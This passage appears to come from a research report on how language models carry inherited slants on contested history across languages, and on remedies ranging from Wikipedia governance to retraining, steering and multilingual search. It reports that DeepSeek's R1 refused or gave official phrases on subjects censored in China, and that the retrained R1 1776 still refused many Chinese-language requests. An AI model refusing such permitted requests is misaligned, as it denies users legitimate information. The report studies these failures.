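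Names are a special case because people use them to be understood as well as to take sides. "Malvinas" is the ordinary Spanish name for the Falkland Islands, including in Spain, but in English it suggests support for Argentina's claim. The United Nations writes "Falkland Islands (Malvinas)" in English and "Islas Malvinas (Falkland Islands)" in Spanish, so each reader sees the familiar name first and learns that there is another. A model could follow this practice for names while giving the same account in both languages of who governs the islands and who claims them.

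Who invented radio depends on what counts as inventing it. Alexander Popov demonstrated a receiver in 1895, and Guglielmo Marconi applied for a patent on a system of wireless telegraphy in 1896. A model can report both facts in every language and explain why people draw different conclusions. By that standard, the gap in how often models mention Popov is mainly a fault in the answers that leave him out, so it would be wrong to correct it by making the Russian answers more like the others.

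Research can settle much of what people dispute about the Treaty of Trianon, but not whether it was unjust. The treaty left roughly three million ethnic Hungarians outside Hungary, and most inhabitants of the territories Hungary lost were not Hungarian. Someone who thinks borders should follow the wishes of the inhabitants will object to some parts of the settlement and defend others, while someone who gives more weight to historic borders may reject nearly all of it. A model should give these facts and arguments in both Hungarian and Romanian, and it should not flatter readers by giving a verdict only to those who are likely to share it.

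### When balance becomes false balance

Reporting both sides misleads people when only one side has evidence. Roman Leljak's figure of 1,654 deaths at Jasenovac is about one-fiftieth of the established figure. A model that gave the two equal space would suggest that historians are divided, and averaging them would produce a figure of about 42,000 deaths, which no evidence supports.

In a milder form of false balance, an answer keeps the facts but obscures their meaning. Under the grading instructions that Ortu and colleagues wrote for their test of revisionist history, an answer fails if it calls political prisoners merely "criminals", as the perpetrators did. It also fails if it replaces a false claim of "economic growth" with "met planned targets" but keeps the celebratory tone. A speech that calls a fabricated story "visionary" fails unless it makes clear that the story is a myth.

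These rules catch evasions that a fact-checker would miss, but they also give a lot of power to whoever writes the reference account. The rule about tone requires an answer to "expose" a fundamental failure or deception, so a dry but accurate paragraph might fail. That requirement is defensible where the evidence of deception is overwhelming, but for a disputed event it would penalise a model for not adopting the reference account's conclusion.

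An accurate account can also look biased. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) mentions studies in which models focused on factual accuracy appeared politically biased because the facts supported one side. A correct account of Jasenovac will seem anti-Croatian to someone who learned the denialist version.

### When uniformity imposes one nation's account

If a model is to give the same answer in every language, someone has to choose the standard, and developers will often default to English. In the medical tests, researchers used English reference answers, so a Japanese or Hindi answer could be marked wrong because it differed from the English one. This does limited harm when the question is how a drug works. For history, the same procedure would treat any departure from the English-language account as an error.

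Many authors have written about a famous war in English, but only two or three may have written about an obscure siege. If the only English history of Ostrel relied on a defeated general's memoirs, copying it into every language would replace one narrow community's account with another's. It would also remove the disagreement between languages that might have alerted a reader.

Some evidence also suggests that a language other than English can preserve better information. In their audit of chatbots on wartime atrocities in Ukraine, Makhortykh and colleagues found that answers about violence against Poles were generally less accurate for specific episodes than for general questions, except when ChatGPT and Bing Chat were asked in Russian. They suggest that Russian-language documents in the training data may describe this violence more accurately. Russian is a large language, and Soviet writers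 had political reasons to publicise the crimes of Ukrainian nationalists, so this isn't a case of a small community preserving a forgotten event. But it does suggest that a partisan source can contain accurate information that other sources lack.

### What if the minority is right?

A minority account may be the accurate one, and a false majority account can last for decades, as it did with the Katyn massacre. In 1940 the Soviet secret police shot about 22,000 Polish officers and other prisoners. The Soviet Union blamed Germany until 1990, and its allies in Eastern Europe censored anyone who disagreed. Polish exiles kept publishing the true account. A model trained in 1980 on text from the Soviet bloc would have learned the lie and might have treated the exiles as a fringe group.

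Counting sources or languages would have failed here. But denialists also describe themselves as a suppressed minority with access to neglected archives, as Leljak did. Being outnumbered is not evidence for or against an account. A better guide is whether the account rests on documents that others can examine, and whether people with no stake in the result reach the same conclusion. Unlike Leljak's figure, the exiles' account of Katyn has survived that kind of scrutiny.

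A model can apply part of this standard by reporting the evidence for each account as well as who holds it. For Ostrel, the model might say that the expulsion appears in the townspeople's letters and the army's own pay records, even if only a few local historians have written about it. A reader can then give those historians more weight than their small number alone would justify. This only works if the historians' writing reaches the model, through training or a search, and a narrow community may be the only group that ever put it online.

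### What the developers' rules say

The fullest published rules are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, a model should describe the significant views on a disputed topic and give each one space according to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence usually agree, but they conflict in a case like Katyn, and that passage doesn't rank them.

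Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives a shorter list of aims. In a 2026 update on elections, Anthropic wrote that Claude's constitution, the company's main statement of the values it wants the model to have, includes the principle of treating different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour.

| Issue | OpenAI's *Model Spec* and localization rules | Anthropic's list of aims |
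|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Space according to acceptance and evidence | Several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking |
| Settled matters | Clear answers without "false neutrality"; genocide and slavery are wrong | Accuracy and completeness on every topic |
| Wording | No subjective terms, except in quotations or with a source | Neutral terms over politically loaded ones, where possible |
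| Language and region | Tone may change; facts and their balance may not | No specific rule |
| Other companies' products | May take a viewpoint, within limits | May reflect the company's own values, within the usage policy |

Both companies therefore want a model to state the same facts in every language and attribute opinions to the people who hold them. Neither asks it to treat a documented crime and its denial equally, since Anthropic's call for several perspectives applies only where consensus is lacking. But Anthropic doesn't specify in its list whose consensus counts. Hungarians may largely agree about Trianon, and so may Romanians, while the two nations disagree. A model that relied only on the consensus in the language of the question would then give different verdicts in Hungarian and Romanian.

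In OpenAI's examples, a model asked about Tiananmen Square should describe the 1989 protests and massacre, mention the name "June Fourth Incident", and explain that China censors the subject. A model breaks OpenAI's rules if it refuses to answer, or if it describes the square's monuments and leaves out 1989, even if everything it says is true.

Another example is harder to reconcile with that principle. When a user asks whether it is acceptable to celebrate Independence Day, the model should give a warm yes, and OpenAI marks an answer that brings up the nation's past injustices as a violation. This is sensible for someone planning a barbecue. But suppose someone in Ostrel asks whether it is acceptable to celebrate Liberation Day. A warm yes would accept the disputed name and leave out the expulsion, while a lecture would be unwelcome. The model should decide how much history to include based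 on the user's purpose, though it could avoid endorsing the name however much it includes.

OpenAI has since updated the document, most recently on August 18, 2026. According to the company's *Model Release Notes*, that update clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for questions such as "Why did the army liberate Ostrel?" The notes mention no change to the rules on contested topics.

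Both companies also make a large exception to their rules by letting businesses that build on their models choose a viewpoint. OpenAI acknowledges that the end user may not know about this choice. A school publisher could instruct an AI history tutor to present only the national account. OpenAI limits this where people expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT, but a student using the publisher's app might expect objectivity too.

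### Who may call a framing skewed?

Historians are the best authorities on what happened and how strong the evidence is, but they have less authority on whether a treaty was just. Their nationality may also influence their judgment, so agreement between historians from opposing sides is more credible than agreement within one country. In 2006, French and German publishers released the first volume of a joint history textbook, with the same content in both languages. The textbook shows that two former enemies can share one account, but anyone is unlikely to repeat that effort for every contested event in a model's training data.

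Speakers know what a name implies in their own language. A historian in London may not notice that the standard local word for an event has become a party slogan, or that a word that sounds partisan in translation is the ordinary one. But majority opinion among speakers can't establish whether a massacre happened, especially if their own state committed it. A developer who consults speakers should also ask people outside the majority, since the descendants of Ostrel's expelled townspeople may now speak another language.

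Wikipedia's editors have the advantage of arguing in public, where anyone can examine their sources and reasons. But their authority depends on the quality of their procedures and sources, and an edition's consensus deserves little weight if its administrators have blocked the people who disagreed.

Developers have the most power over how a model answers a question about a historical dispute, even though they have the least expertise in it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argues that AI needs a clear public framework for how it should behave. Outsiders can object to published rules, but a developer's choice of training data, raters and examples also affects how a model describes a war, whether or not the developer intends to take a side. Developers could make that power easier to challenge by publishing the reference accounts they use for contested events, along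 with their sources and the names of the historians and speakers they consulted.

Governments also want to influence models' answers. A US executive order from July 2025 addressed the political neutrality of AI that federal agencies buy (Fortune, 2025), and Axios noted that it created new compliance risks for companies. A government can reasonably set standards for what it buys, but it is a poor judge of accounts of its own wars. A developer that sells to many governments may also face incompatible demands about the same event.

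## What can correct an inherited viewpoint, and at what cost?

Editors corrected Croatian Wikipedia's account of Jasenovac without help from any model developer. Such a correction can reach every model trained on the new text, but this one came more than a decade after the first complaints. Developers can act faster by changing the text they train on, how they train or how their chatbots answer, but each change reaches only their own models.

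### Recruiting editors, and closing editions that have none

The end of the takeover brought people back to the Croatian edition. From 2020 to early 2022, more than 200 editors a month made at least five edits, compared with about 150 in 2014. By July 2024 the number had dropped to about 135, lower than when the nationalist group was in charge. The edition now has 14 administrators and almost 237,000 articles, roughly 1,750 for each regular editor.

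Much less is known about what those articles now contain. In June 2021 Smallbones reported that editors were rewriting them, but that the Wikimedia Foundation's outside expert considered the work unfinished and thought the banned administrators might try to retake the edition with new accounts. There seems to be no later published review of the content. The experts who checked 250 random articles in 2011 rated almost all of them neutral, so repeating that check would reveal little. A more useful review would compare the 2019 and current versions of every article on the Ustaše, the camps and the wars of the 1990s.

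A new Wikipedia edition can recruit speakers before it opens. The trial Wikipedia in Nawat, an Indigenous language of El Salvador, had been dormant for years. According to Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026), a group revived it by organising speakers and training them in the technical work, and the edition then won approval. Wikimedia's Language Committee looks for evidence that a new edition is viable and that the language community wants it. This process protects the language better than it protects the history written in it, because a few volunteers trained by one organisation are still a narrow community.

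Few Greenlanders ever contributed to the Greenlandic edition. Its only active administrator, who had academic expertise in the language, had to keep finding and deleting machine-made text, according to the committee's decision on Meta-Wiki. Closing the edition ended this supply of bad Greenlandic, and little local history was lost because so few Greenlanders had written for it. But the closure also removed a public place where speakers might one day have written their own history. Closing an edition with ten active speakers would do more harm, since a model would then have to rely even more on what outsiders wrote.

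### Outside review of administrators

When a faction controls a Wikipedia edition's elections and decides which users are blocked, only someone outside the edition can remove it. The Wikimedia Foundation has intervened in several editions since 2021, though in the Croatian edition volunteers from other Wikimedia projects did most of the work of removing the faction.

| Edition | Who lost access | What the public learned |
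|---|---|---|
| Croatian, 2020–21 | One person banned from all projects, others stripped of administrators' rights | A public discussion, then a published assessment |
| Chinese, 2021 | Seven people banned, 12 more stripped of rights | A statement citing "community capture" |
| Arabic and Persian, 2022 | 16 people banned, including seven Arabic administrators | A statement citing conflicts of interest |
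| Serbian, 2026 | At least six people banned, after which three administrators resigned | No explanation |

The bans of six Serbian Wikipedia editors on 30 March 2026 went further than the removal of a single administrator. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) suggests that the decision was probably influenced by complaints about nationalist articles, which Serbian magazines had published in 2024 and 2025. But an experienced Serbian editor told the writers that the six had no apparent connection to one another, and that they included supporters of the government, opponents of it and people who rarely edited political subjects. The Foundation has not published its case, so nobody outside it can tell whether it removed a source of slant or a group of active editors who had broken some other rule.

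The bans also removed scarce labour. In April 2026 the Serbian edition had only 10 active administrators for 704,000 articles, so losing even three matters. In the Chinese case, four of the administrators who lost their rights had been among that edition's ten most active.

The Foundation can have good reasons for secrecy, since publishing its evidence could expose the people who complained. Saudi Arabia arrested two Wikipedia editors in 2020, and courts later sentenced them to 32 and 8 years in prison. The Foundation could still publish which articles its reviewers examined and what was wrong with them, as the Croatian assessment did, without naming anyone.

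People who are banned can still write elsewhere. After the Chinese case, members of the banned group built Qiuwen Baike, an encyclopedia that started from Chinese Wikipedia's articles. A developer who collects Chinese web pages may now train on both encyclopedias.

The Croatian assessment recommended a more lasting change: that the related editions choose their administrators jointly and consider merging. False accounts would have less weight in a joint vote. One Croatian administrator's roughly 80 false accounts equal 44% of the Croatian edition's 181 monthly active editors, but only 14% of the 583 across the four related editions. However, Serbian editors would make up 55% of the joint electorate and Croatian editors 31%, so a faction that won over the Serbian edition could gain control of all four. Speakers who regard Croatian as a separate language would also object. In 2026 the editions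 were still separate.

### A common rule on neutrality

Most of Wikipedia's roughly 340 editions have no page of their own for the neutral point of view (NPOV) rule. In March 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation announced a working group on common standards for the rule. JPxG, Oltrepier and HaeB (2025) reported in *WMF to explore "common standards" for NPOV policies* that it was unclear how the group would affect the editions' independence. That August the Foundation's board chair and chief executive wrote in an update that the group would also propose a research method for assessing how the rule works on contentious topics (Wikimedia Foundation, 2025).

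The proposed standard, a few short paragraphs in plain language, appeared in June 2026. Risker (2026), in *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*, explains that leaders of small editions had neither the time nor the experience to write their own policies, and that English Wikipedia's policy was too long and complex to copy. Under the proposed standard, articles should reflect the range of knowledge in reliable published sources, and "neither editor consensus nor other policies and guidelines can supersede" neutrality. Editors from all projects had until 15 July to discuss the proposal.

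The blocked Croatian editors could have quoted that clause, but local administrators would still have decided what counted as neutral, because the standard creates no appeal body. An editor who commented on Risker's article similarly argued that editions would still settle neutrality by something close to a vote, and that the results would keep differing between editions. The rule also does not govern which sources editors use, so editors in Ostrel who read only local histories would still write "liberation".

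Others worry about too much central control. *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, criticises the Foundation for standardising the neutrality policy and for issuing guidance to the researchers who study it. A body that sets a rule and advises on how to measure compliance has an interest in favourable results, although the guidance recommends comparing Wikipedia with outside sources.

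### Adding text, or making one source count for less

If a historical society wrote most of the local text about Ostrel, a developer can, without waiting for Wikipedia, add other text or give the society's text less weight. These two changes affect the English account differently.

Of the 100 local sentences about the town, the society's 80 use "liberation" and the other 20 use "capture". This example adds 1,000 English sentences that use "sack", each counted as 0.02 of a local sentence. The table shows how often the model would use each word when it answers in the local language.

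| Change to the training text | "Liberation" | "Capture" | "Sack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Count the society's sentences at a quarter of their weight | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Add 200 newspaper sentences, 60 with "liberation" and 140 with "capture" | 44% | 50% | 6% |

Reducing the society's weight doubles the English word's share, though nobody decided that English historians were more reliable. Adding newspapers reduces the influence of both the society and the English text. If the society had written all 100 local sentences, no change in weight could add another local account, and lowering the society's weight would only increase the English account's share.

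Giving a source less weight also reduces the model's knowledge, as deleting Persian text did in Oji and colleagues' experiment. A model trained on less text about Ostrel may generate more false claims about it.

Adding text is more attractive but slower. Somebody has to find the newspapers, scan them, correct the errors software makes in reading old print, and pay the owners. The archive may also be one-sided. A national library may hold forty years of newspapers from a dictatorship and very little by the people the regime expelled. In the Llama experiment, even unscripted news from state-controlled papers made the answers more favourable to China. For contested history, memoirs, court records and the newspapers of minorities and emigrants are probably more useful per page than more issues of the official daily.

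No experiment described here has added an archive to a small language's training text and then measured the model's account of history. The case for adding one rests on the Llama result, which shows that a few thousand added documents can change a model's answers, and on the assumption that varied documents would make those answers more varied.

### Removing near-copies

Developers already remove repeated text, mainly to save computing time and improve quality. Tatariya and colleagues treated two articles as near-copies if their similarity exceeded 0.85 on this measure:

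similarity = passages the two articles share ÷ all the different passages in either

Most of the articles this catches are templates. In the edition written in Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, 48 articles contained the same sentence about a town in one district. Deleting such articles rarely made the team's models worse, but none of the tests concerned viewpoint.

Removing copies helps when other websites have copied a slanted history article, because the model then trains on it once instead of fifty times. But it can also discard a correction. Suppose an article contains 1,000 different five-word sequences, and an editor corrects it by replacing ten scattered words, such as "collection" with "concentration" before "camp". Each replacement changes up to five sequences, so the two versions still share about 950 of their 1,050 combined sequences, a similarity of about 0.90. The software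 would treat them as copies and keep one, regardless of which is correct.

With little effort, a developer could keep the most recent version of each Wikipedia article and delete older copies that even loosely match it. This remedy assumes that the newest version is the best, which was false for Croatian Wikipedia for about ten years.

### Recording who wrote the text

Wikipedia stores every version of every article, with the date and the username or IP address of whoever saved it. Training collections usually keep only the text and a web address. If developers kept the edit history too, they could replace the Croatian edition's history articles from the years when a small group controlled it with versions from 2005 or 2023. They could also check how much of a model's training text about one war came from five accounts.

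Labels might also help the model itself. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao and colleagues (2025) put each page's web address in front of its text for most of pretraining. The models learned faster, and putting Wikipedia's address in front of a prompt made harmful output less likely, so they had linked the address with a way of writing. A model trained with labels such as "Croatian edition, 2019" might learn to separate that edition's terms from the rest of Croatian. Nobody seems to have tried this with contested history, and the model would still need a default for prompts without a label.

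The main danger is to the writers, because a public collection that linked every sentence to an account would make it easier to find everyone who had written about a massacre that a government denies. Developers could avoid most of this danger by storing counts instead of names, such as the share of text from the five busiest accounts.

### Translating from larger languages

Translation is the quickest way to fill a small edition, and volunteers and machines already do a great deal of it. In *Ten thousand translated articles*, 7804j defends AI-assisted translation, arguing that someone has already found the sources, built the structure and identified the gaps. Reusing that work has no drawback for an article on a chemical element, but in an article on a war, much of the framing comes from the sources and structure, so even a careful translator carries it over.

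Careless translation is common too. Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedia editions estimated that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. In the Inuktitut edition, from Arctic Canada, the magazine estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained uncorrected machine translation. Translation programs then learn from these pages and repeat the errors in the next round of articles.

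Translation can also carry a small edition's framing into English. Bluerasberry and colleagues report that in March 2026 English Wikipedia prohibited editors from using language models to write articles, but it still lets them use a model to help translate articles from other editions. One commenter on their article had found very poor English articles that turned out to be translations from the Serbian edition. A small community's account of an obscure siege could enter the English edition this way, and many more models would then be trained on it.

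A safer method would be to translate several accounts of a contested event and label where each came from. An Ostrel edition with accounts translated from both English and the expelled townspeople's language would at least contain the disagreement. This would mean more work for the edition's few editors.

### Training a model to agree with itself

After pretraining, a developer can train a model to give matching answers in different languages. In a common method, the developer asks the model the same question in many languages, marks the most frequent answer as preferred and the others as rejected, and trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely in every language. *CALM* (Wang et al., 2025) applied this method to medical and common-sense questions. Both accuracy and agreement across languages improved, more so when training included more languages.

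Those questions have right answers that many languages record independently, but the vote is much less reliable for Ostrel. Suppose a model uses "sack" in 11 languages and "liberation" in the local one. If it learned about the siege in all 11 languages from one English history, the vote counts that book 11 times. Training would then replace the local society's word with the English historian's, and measured consistency would improve.

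Training only on facts would do less harm. A developer could check that the model gives the same dates and death tolls and reports the same expulsions in each language, and leave names and judgements out of the vote. But someone would have to decide in advance which claims are facts, which is difficult for the events people argue about most.

### Asking a wider range of people

Developers also train models on preferences, by showing people two answers and recording which they prefer. A simplified calculation suggests that recruiting a balanced group of raters from more countries may leave a model's inherited slant unchanged.

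In the standard mathematical treatment, with enough comparisons, training moves a choice between two words like this:

new odds = old odds × (raters' odds)^(1 ÷ β)

The setting β controls how closely the trained model must stay to the original, pretrained model. Suppose the pretrained model writes "liberation" 80% of the time and "sack" 20%, so the odds of "liberation" over "sack" are 4 to 1. With β set to 1, the results are as follows.

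| Raters who prefer "liberation" | How often the trained model uses it |
|---|---|
| 80% | 94% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |

Raters who share the model's slant strengthen it. Evenly divided raters cancel one another out, so the model keeps using the society's word. Developers often set β well below 1, which gives a lopsided group of raters more influence but does not change the middle row.

Descendants of the army and of the expelled townspeople may each favor their own side's name, but both might prefer a third answer that reports both names to one that uses only the other side's. Raters can choose that answer only if developers show it to them, so the range of answers may matter as much as the range of raters.

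Data from varied speakers is expensive, and much of it is in English. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk et al., 2024) contains conversations and ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, but almost all the conversations are in English. A Hungarian who rates an English answer about Trianon contributes a Hungarian's opinion but may never see the wording the model uses in Hungarian. The language of the examples can matter, as it did in the Llama experiment.

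### Steering a finished model

Steering changes a model's internal numbers while it answers, without retraining it. To steer a model towards reporting several accounts, researchers could collect its activity while it writes answers that do so and while it writes one-sided answers, then add the average difference:

new activity = old activity + strength × (average for several accounts − average for one)

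If the change is too weak, it has no effect, and if it is too strong, the text becomes repetitive or goes off topic. The best evidence that such changes can work in several languages comes from Lu and colleagues, who improved a small model's recall of facts, a simpler goal than fairness.

Steering can't supply an account the model never learned. If the training data had no text about the expulsion, the steered model may write "some historians disagree" and then make up what they disagree about. A correction that works in one language may also fail in others. Qi and colleagues' altered fact about Steve Jobs, for example, hardly carried over to Greek. Developers would therefore have to test each language, including those their staff can't read.

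### A model retrained to discuss censored subjects

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to remove the Chinese government's influence from DeepSeek's R1, an already trained model that often refused questions about subjects censored in China or answered with official phrases. Perplexity had experts list about 300 such subjects, gathered 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and retrained the model on factual answers. It named the result R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. On Perplexity's own test of more than 1,000 examples, the model answered the sensitive questions, and its scores in mathematics and reasoning hardly changed.

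Perplexity's R1 1776 did less well in Chinese. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported that a developer known as xlr8harder had tested models with 50 requests involving criticism of China's government, such as writing an essay on its internet censorship. R1 1776 refused many of the requests when they were in Chinese. The developer suspected that the training had not fully carried over between languages, even though Perplexity had used prompts from several languages.

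Refusals are also the easiest part of the problem to see. A model that agrees to write about an event may still use the official name for it and the official list of causes, and neither test measured whether this happened. R1 1776 is dated, since DeepSeek has released several newer models, but it shows that a correction can work well in the language where most people check it and poorly in the language where the influence was strongest.

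### Asking for several accounts

Users can ask for more than one viewpoint. For example, "What happened at Ostrel in 1684, what do different groups call it, and what evidence does each rely on?" is a better question than "Who liberated Ostrel?" A developer can put a similar instruction in the hidden text that a chatbot reads before each conversation. Either method costs almost nothing and takes effect at once.

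Li and colleagues found, using the peacekeeper and citizen instructions in BorderLines, that instructions can move a model's answers a long way in either direction. Any method that lets a developer reduce a slant therefore lets somebody else increase it. Asking for several accounts can also create false balance, because a model told to give two sides will produce a second side even when the subject is the atrocities at the Jasenovac concentration camp.

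### Searching in several languages

A chatbot that searches before it answers can use accounts missing from its training data. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* with BordIRLines, which adds Wikipedia passages to 720 of the BorderLines questions. For each question, a search system picked the ten best-matching passages. In one version of the test, it searched only the Wikipedia edition in the language of the question. In another, it also searched the English edition and those in the other claimants' languages, which for Ceuta meant searching in Spanish, English and Arabic. The team ran every question ten times.

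Searching only in the user's language had mixed effects on how often a model's answers agreed across languages. Agreement rose from 64.2% to 74.3% for Command-R, a model built to work with search results, but fell from 79.9% to 77.2% for GPT-4o and from 78.6% to 71.7% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Each question came with the account from its own language's edition, so models that had been fairly consistent when answering from memory became less consistent.

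Searching in all the relevant languages worked better than searching in one. Command-R's agreement rose to 78.7%, and its language gap fell from 28.7 without search to 12.2 with a search in one language and 5.9 with several. GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from 23.6 to 0.9. On Crimea, GPT-4o-mini's answers favoured Russia without the retrieved passages and Ukraine with them. Most of those passages supported Ukraine's position.

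The passages themselves had a strong effect. When the team gave models passages only from editions in languages other than the user's, the gap turned negative, meaning that asking in a country's language made the models less likely to favour that country. This is good evidence that the editions' accounts differ and that the differences affect models' answers. It also means that the protection depends on the quality of the articles.

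Several of the team's results suggest that agreement should not be the goal. Searching English alone produced the most consistent answers, but a model that uses the same ten English passages for everyone will give everyone the same answer, even if the passages are unfair.

Searching in several languages also did little for people who asked in English, because 93.9% of the passages retrieved for them came from the English edition, the largest, as did 94.8% of those the model cited. They would therefore rarely see a rival account. In other languages, the use of passages in the user's language varied widely. Korean passages made up 54.7% of what GPT-4o received for Korean questions but only 28.5% of what it cited. Among languages with little text, the share of citations in the user's language ranged from none to all.

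Even a neutral passage didn't always produce a neutral answer. Six governments claim the Spratly Islands, and the search returned the same English passage about them for questions in every language. GPT-4o used it to support Vietnam's claim when the question was in Vietnamese and China's claim when the question was in Chinese. Balanced sources can't fully correct a model if its interpretation of them changes with the language of the question.

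*Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) describes an attempt to correct an inherited viewpoint by making the model compare the arguments in retrieved passages before it answers. On disputed territories, GPT-4o's scores on two measures of agreement were 15% and 19.6% higher than with ordinary search. Both measures also counted whether the answers named the country that controls the territory, so part of the gain reflects better recall of that fact.

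All these tests took both their questions and their passages from Wikipedia, and Li and colleagues gave the models their instructions in English. The search covered only articles about the territory and its claimants, so it left out the propaganda sites, forums and newspapers that a chatbot would find on the open web. The chatbot would also have to translate its searches and read more text for each answer, which would take longer. There may be only one page about an event in a small language.

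### Do developers test for this?

The largest developers publish tests of political even-handedness, but these mostly concern American politics in English. In November 2025, Anthropic tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics. The requests in each pair came from opposite political sides, such as essays for and against the same policy, and a language model compared the depth and quality of the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic has since repeated the test on later models. When it first described the test, it acknowledged that the test focuses on American politics and doesn't cover other countries.

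OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, each phrased from several political positions. A model judge checks the answers for faults such as presenting one side's case more fully, stating opinions as the model's own or dismissing the user's view. OpenAI reported 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors. It started with American English and wrote that early results from other regions showed the same kinds of bias.

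A model could do very well on both tests and still call the siege of Ostrel a liberation whenever someone asks in the local language. Pairing requests by political side is still a useful design that developers could adapt. A test could ask for a school essay on the Treaty of Trianon from a Hungarian and a Romanian point of view, in both languages, then check whether all four essays mention the same main facts. Judges would be the main expense, since each pair of languages needs people who know both the history and the connotations of the words.

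### Agreement can hide an influence without removing it

A model trained to match its answers across languages may learn to do so only for the kinds of question it was trained on. It might give the same death toll for Jasenovac in Croatian and English when asked directly, yet still write "collection camp" in a Croatian museum label. Ortu and colleagues found that the type of request strongly affected how often models fell short of the factual account, so a developer who tests only direct questions could easily miss such failures.

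Forcing a model's answers to agree across languages also removes the differences that might have alerted an outsider to a slant. The slant may then survive in emphasis and word choice, and nobody will have an obvious reason to look for it.

This is a strong reason to correct the text where possible, and to judge every other remedy by something besides consistency. Developers could keep the uncorrected model and ask both versions for the same unusual things, such as eulogies, exam questions and captions in the affected language. They could also try to undo the correction with a small amount of further training on unrelated text. If the old terms come back quickly, the correction had suppressed them without teaching the model a better account.

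### Correction moves the power to someone else

Every remedy in training shifts power over a model's viewpoint from editors to developers and their raters. Perplexity chose the 300 subjects on which to correct R1, and another company might have listed subjects on which American models are evasive. Most people would prefer the corrected model's factual answers to official slogans, but neither the Chinese nor the American public had any say in the list.

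In some ways a developer has more power than the administrators of Croatian Wikipedia did, because its choices are harder to trace and correct. Wikipedia kept a record of the administrators' blocks and deletions, and volunteers eventually used it to prove what the administrators had done. A critic could also point to a sentence, name the account that wrote it and propose a replacement. Users of a chatbot can't see which rater preferred "liberation" or which filter discarded a newspaper, and they can't edit what the model has learned.

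An uncorrected model still passes on whatever account its training text favoured, so leaving it alone doesn't avoid the problem. But the objection does affect which remedies to try first. Adding newspapers, archives and minority memoirs gives a model more to draw on without settling which account is right, and search results come with links that readers can open. Preference training and steering build the developers' judgement into the model, where nobody else can inspect it. Developers who use these methods for contested history could publish a record of each correction, with its date, its reasons and the languages they tested, so that people who know the event can challenge it.

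### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Evidence that it corrects a slanted account | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting editors | Moderate: Croatian articles changed after editors returned, though other things changed too | Years of volunteers' time | New editors share the old ones' views |
| Outside review of administrators | Moderate: it ended the Croatian takeover | Loss of experienced administrators | Secret decisions that nobody can check |
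| A common neutrality rule | None yet | Low | No one outside the edition enforces it |
| Closing editions without speakers | None for history; it stops bad text | Low | Speakers lose a place to write |
| Adding newspapers, books and archives | Indirect: added news changed a model's answers | High: scanning and licences | The archive is one-sided too |
| Limiting a source's weight | Arithmetic only | Low | The model knows less, and the English account gains |
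| Removing near-copies | None for viewpoint; quality holds or improves | Low | The software keeps the wrong version |
| Recording who wrote the text | Indirect: models respond to source labels | Moderate | Exposure of authors to their governments |
| Translating from larger languages | None | Low with machines, high with careful editors | Imported framing that looks local |
| Consistency training | Good for questions with one right answer, none for contested history | Moderate | The majority account wins everywhere |
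| Preferences from varied speakers | Little, and mostly in English | High | Divided raters leave the slant in place |
| Steering | Good for recalling facts in six languages, none for fairness | Low to run, high to test | Uneven effects between languages |
| Asking for several accounts | Moderate: instructions halved one model's gap on territories | Very low | False balance |
| Searching in several languages | Good for territorial disputes, with Wikipedia as the only source | Slower and dearer answers | Poor pages, or one-sided reading of good ones |
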